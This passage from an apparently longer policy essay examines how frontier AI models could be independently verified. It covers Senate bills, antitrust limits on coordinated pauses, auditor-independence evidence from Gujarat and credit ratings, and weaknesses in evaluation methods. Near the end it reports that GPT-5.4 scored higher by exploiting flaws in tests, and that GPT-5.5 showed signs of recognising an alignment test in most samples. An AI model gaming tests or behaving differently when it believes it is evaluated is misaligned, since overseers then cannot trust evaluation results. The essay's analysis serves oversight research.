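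Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory government testing in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make developers of the most powerful models submit them to the Department of Energy before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). A year later, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

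Other senators were negotiating a legal duty for developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the commerce secretary might be able to request proof that they were doing so. The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), thought it unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles that included a federal testing role, according to *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*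 (Roll Call, 2026).

Officials with the power to approve models could use that power for political ends. The June suspension of two Anthropic models came four months after the company's dispute with President Trump over military and surveillance uses. No public evidence shows that the dispute led to the suspension, but Anthropic's customers could reasonably wonder whether it did.

This is a strong argument against giving officials unlimited discretion, but an approval law can limit their discretion. The June suspension happened without such a law. The FRONTIER Act would require the secretary to give reasons for an order, justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one, and defend it in court. By contrast, the White House has kept its framework for voluntary reviews secret, and LaCasse notes that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it.

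Regulators can also become too close to the companies they oversee, or too attached to their own past decisions, as the FAA was with the 737 MAX. An agency that approved an AI model could be just as reluctant to withdraw it.

### Pausing together

If two firms are each willing to hold back as long as the other does, they could agree to do so. Lehane says OpenAI wants shared standards for when development should slow or stop, and is willing to start building industry standards without the government. But American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement not to release better products looks like one.

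Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, the Associated Press reported in September 2026. Altman said safety work didn't have to wait for one. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The subscribers would need more than matching statements to win, because executives can hold the same opinion without an agreement. But private plaintiffs can recover triple damages, which gives the companies' lawyers good reason to discourage talks about safety.

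The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about safety in 1978. A professional society of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, claiming that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court ruled that antitrust law doesn't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful. There are also good reasons to be suspicious of cooperation in the name of the public interest. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint programme on anti-pollution equipment to delay that equipment. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing.

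An agreement to run the same danger tests before release would be easier to defend than an agreement to stop releasing models. A Senate bill listed in AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) would clarify how antitrust law applies to sharing information about frontier models' risks, though sharing such information is a much smaller step than pausing together. Its sponsor introduced the bill on 23 July, and AIP lists no later action.

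A legal pause would still need inspectors. Each company would worry that the others were secretly training better models, and none would want a rival searching its data centres. An American agreement also would not bind DeepSeek or Moonshot AI.

### Does it matter who pays the judge?

The best evidence on how to hire honest auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

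Researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of punishment by the regulator, made most of the cuts. Some auditors worked under both systems at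 the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of the money mattered. Re-checks alone could have had a large effect. If engineers repeat a random fifth of all readings, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance of having at least one of them re-checked.

Credit ratings provide a cleaner test of whether payment affects judgment. Rating agencies used to charge investors, but around 1970 they began charging bond issuers instead. Moody's switched first, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed for corporate bonds in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose to match Moody's, mainly for bonds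 that were likely to bring in larger fees or had weaker credit. The study can't rule out that S&P had previously been too strict, but that wouldn't explain why the size of the fee mattered.

Credit ratings paid for by issuers failed badly before the 2008 financial crisis. The official inquiry found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Poor models and a nationwide fall in house prices contributed, so the fees were not the only cause. But issuers could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the most generous one.

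Competition seems to have made this worse. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained business, its larger rivals gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting default. Competing AI verifiers may likewise try to please the developers that hire them. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to issuers of certain complex securities, but the final law only ordered a study of the idea.

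Who chooses the judge, and who can replace it, seems to matter at least as much as who pays for the work. A judge that takes no money from the developer isn't necessarily independent. METR took no payment for its study of Anthropic but depended on the company for access, and in experiments by Moore and colleagues, agents paid flat fees still favoured their own side. Drug companies pay for much of the FDA's review work, but they can't choose another regulator if they dislike its decisions.

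SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act deal with only part of this problem. SB 813 forbids verifiers to accept fees that depend on their findings, and the federal bill has the same rule for its annual compliance audits. Under both, the developer still picks the firm, and the firm knows the developer will decide whether to renew its contract. The federal bill offsets this somewhat, since a verifier could lose its licence for passing models with inadequate safeguards, and officials could order a new assessment to reproduce its findings, much like the re-checks in Gujarat. Congress could go further by having the Commerce Department assign the verifiers.

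### People, access and methods

Random assignment works best when there are many qualified auditors, and AI has few. The FRONTIER Act's duty to hire a verifier would not begin until a year after the government licensed one with room for clients, so it would never begin if nobody qualified. Verifiers would also have to show they were independent of the AI industry, where many people with the right skills have worked.

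METR spent more than eleven weeks on one question about one company, so continuous assessment of several developers would need far more people. Governments are also short of qualified people, and they can't offer recruits shares in a company worth a trillion dollars. They can still build capable teams. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, found attacks by GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI's own test gave no reason to expect.

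Congress could fix the access problem more easily. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers a legal right to unredacted records, staff and systems, whereas METR has to negotiate access with each developer. But verifiers would still need help from the developer's staff, who would know the model best, including how to get the strongest performance from it.

Evaluators also lack reliable methods, as OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) illustrates:

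- When the UK's AI Security Institute let models use ten times as much text in hacking tests, their performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit. A test that stopped earlier would have understated the danger.
- METR measured how long a task GPT-5.4 could complete, judged by how long a person would need. Its first estimate was about 13 hours, but this fell to about 6 when reviewers excluded successes the model had achieved by exploiting flaws in the tests.
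- Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, led GPT-5.5 to believe that a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its reasoning showed signs that it recognised an alignment test.

The playbook leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment. Developers have the same difficulties, so the lack of methods is a reason to distrust anyone's confident verdict rather than to prefer the developer's. It also weakens the comparison with Gujarat, where engineers could repeat a measurement and expect roughly the same result.

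A judge with the power to stop a release could also discourage testing. The firm in the earlier example preferred to skip a test because an alarm would have stopped its launch. Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act could avoid this problem by choosing their own tests, using methods the government had approved. But staff also run informal tests when something looks odd, and a company could quietly discourage those.

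Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith safety research, and pilots who report mistakes to NASA already have similar protection. Lawmakers could promise not to fine a developer for a danger it found and reported promptly. That would help with small problems and past mistakes. It would have less effect on a company three weeks from a launch, which fears losing the launch more than being fined.
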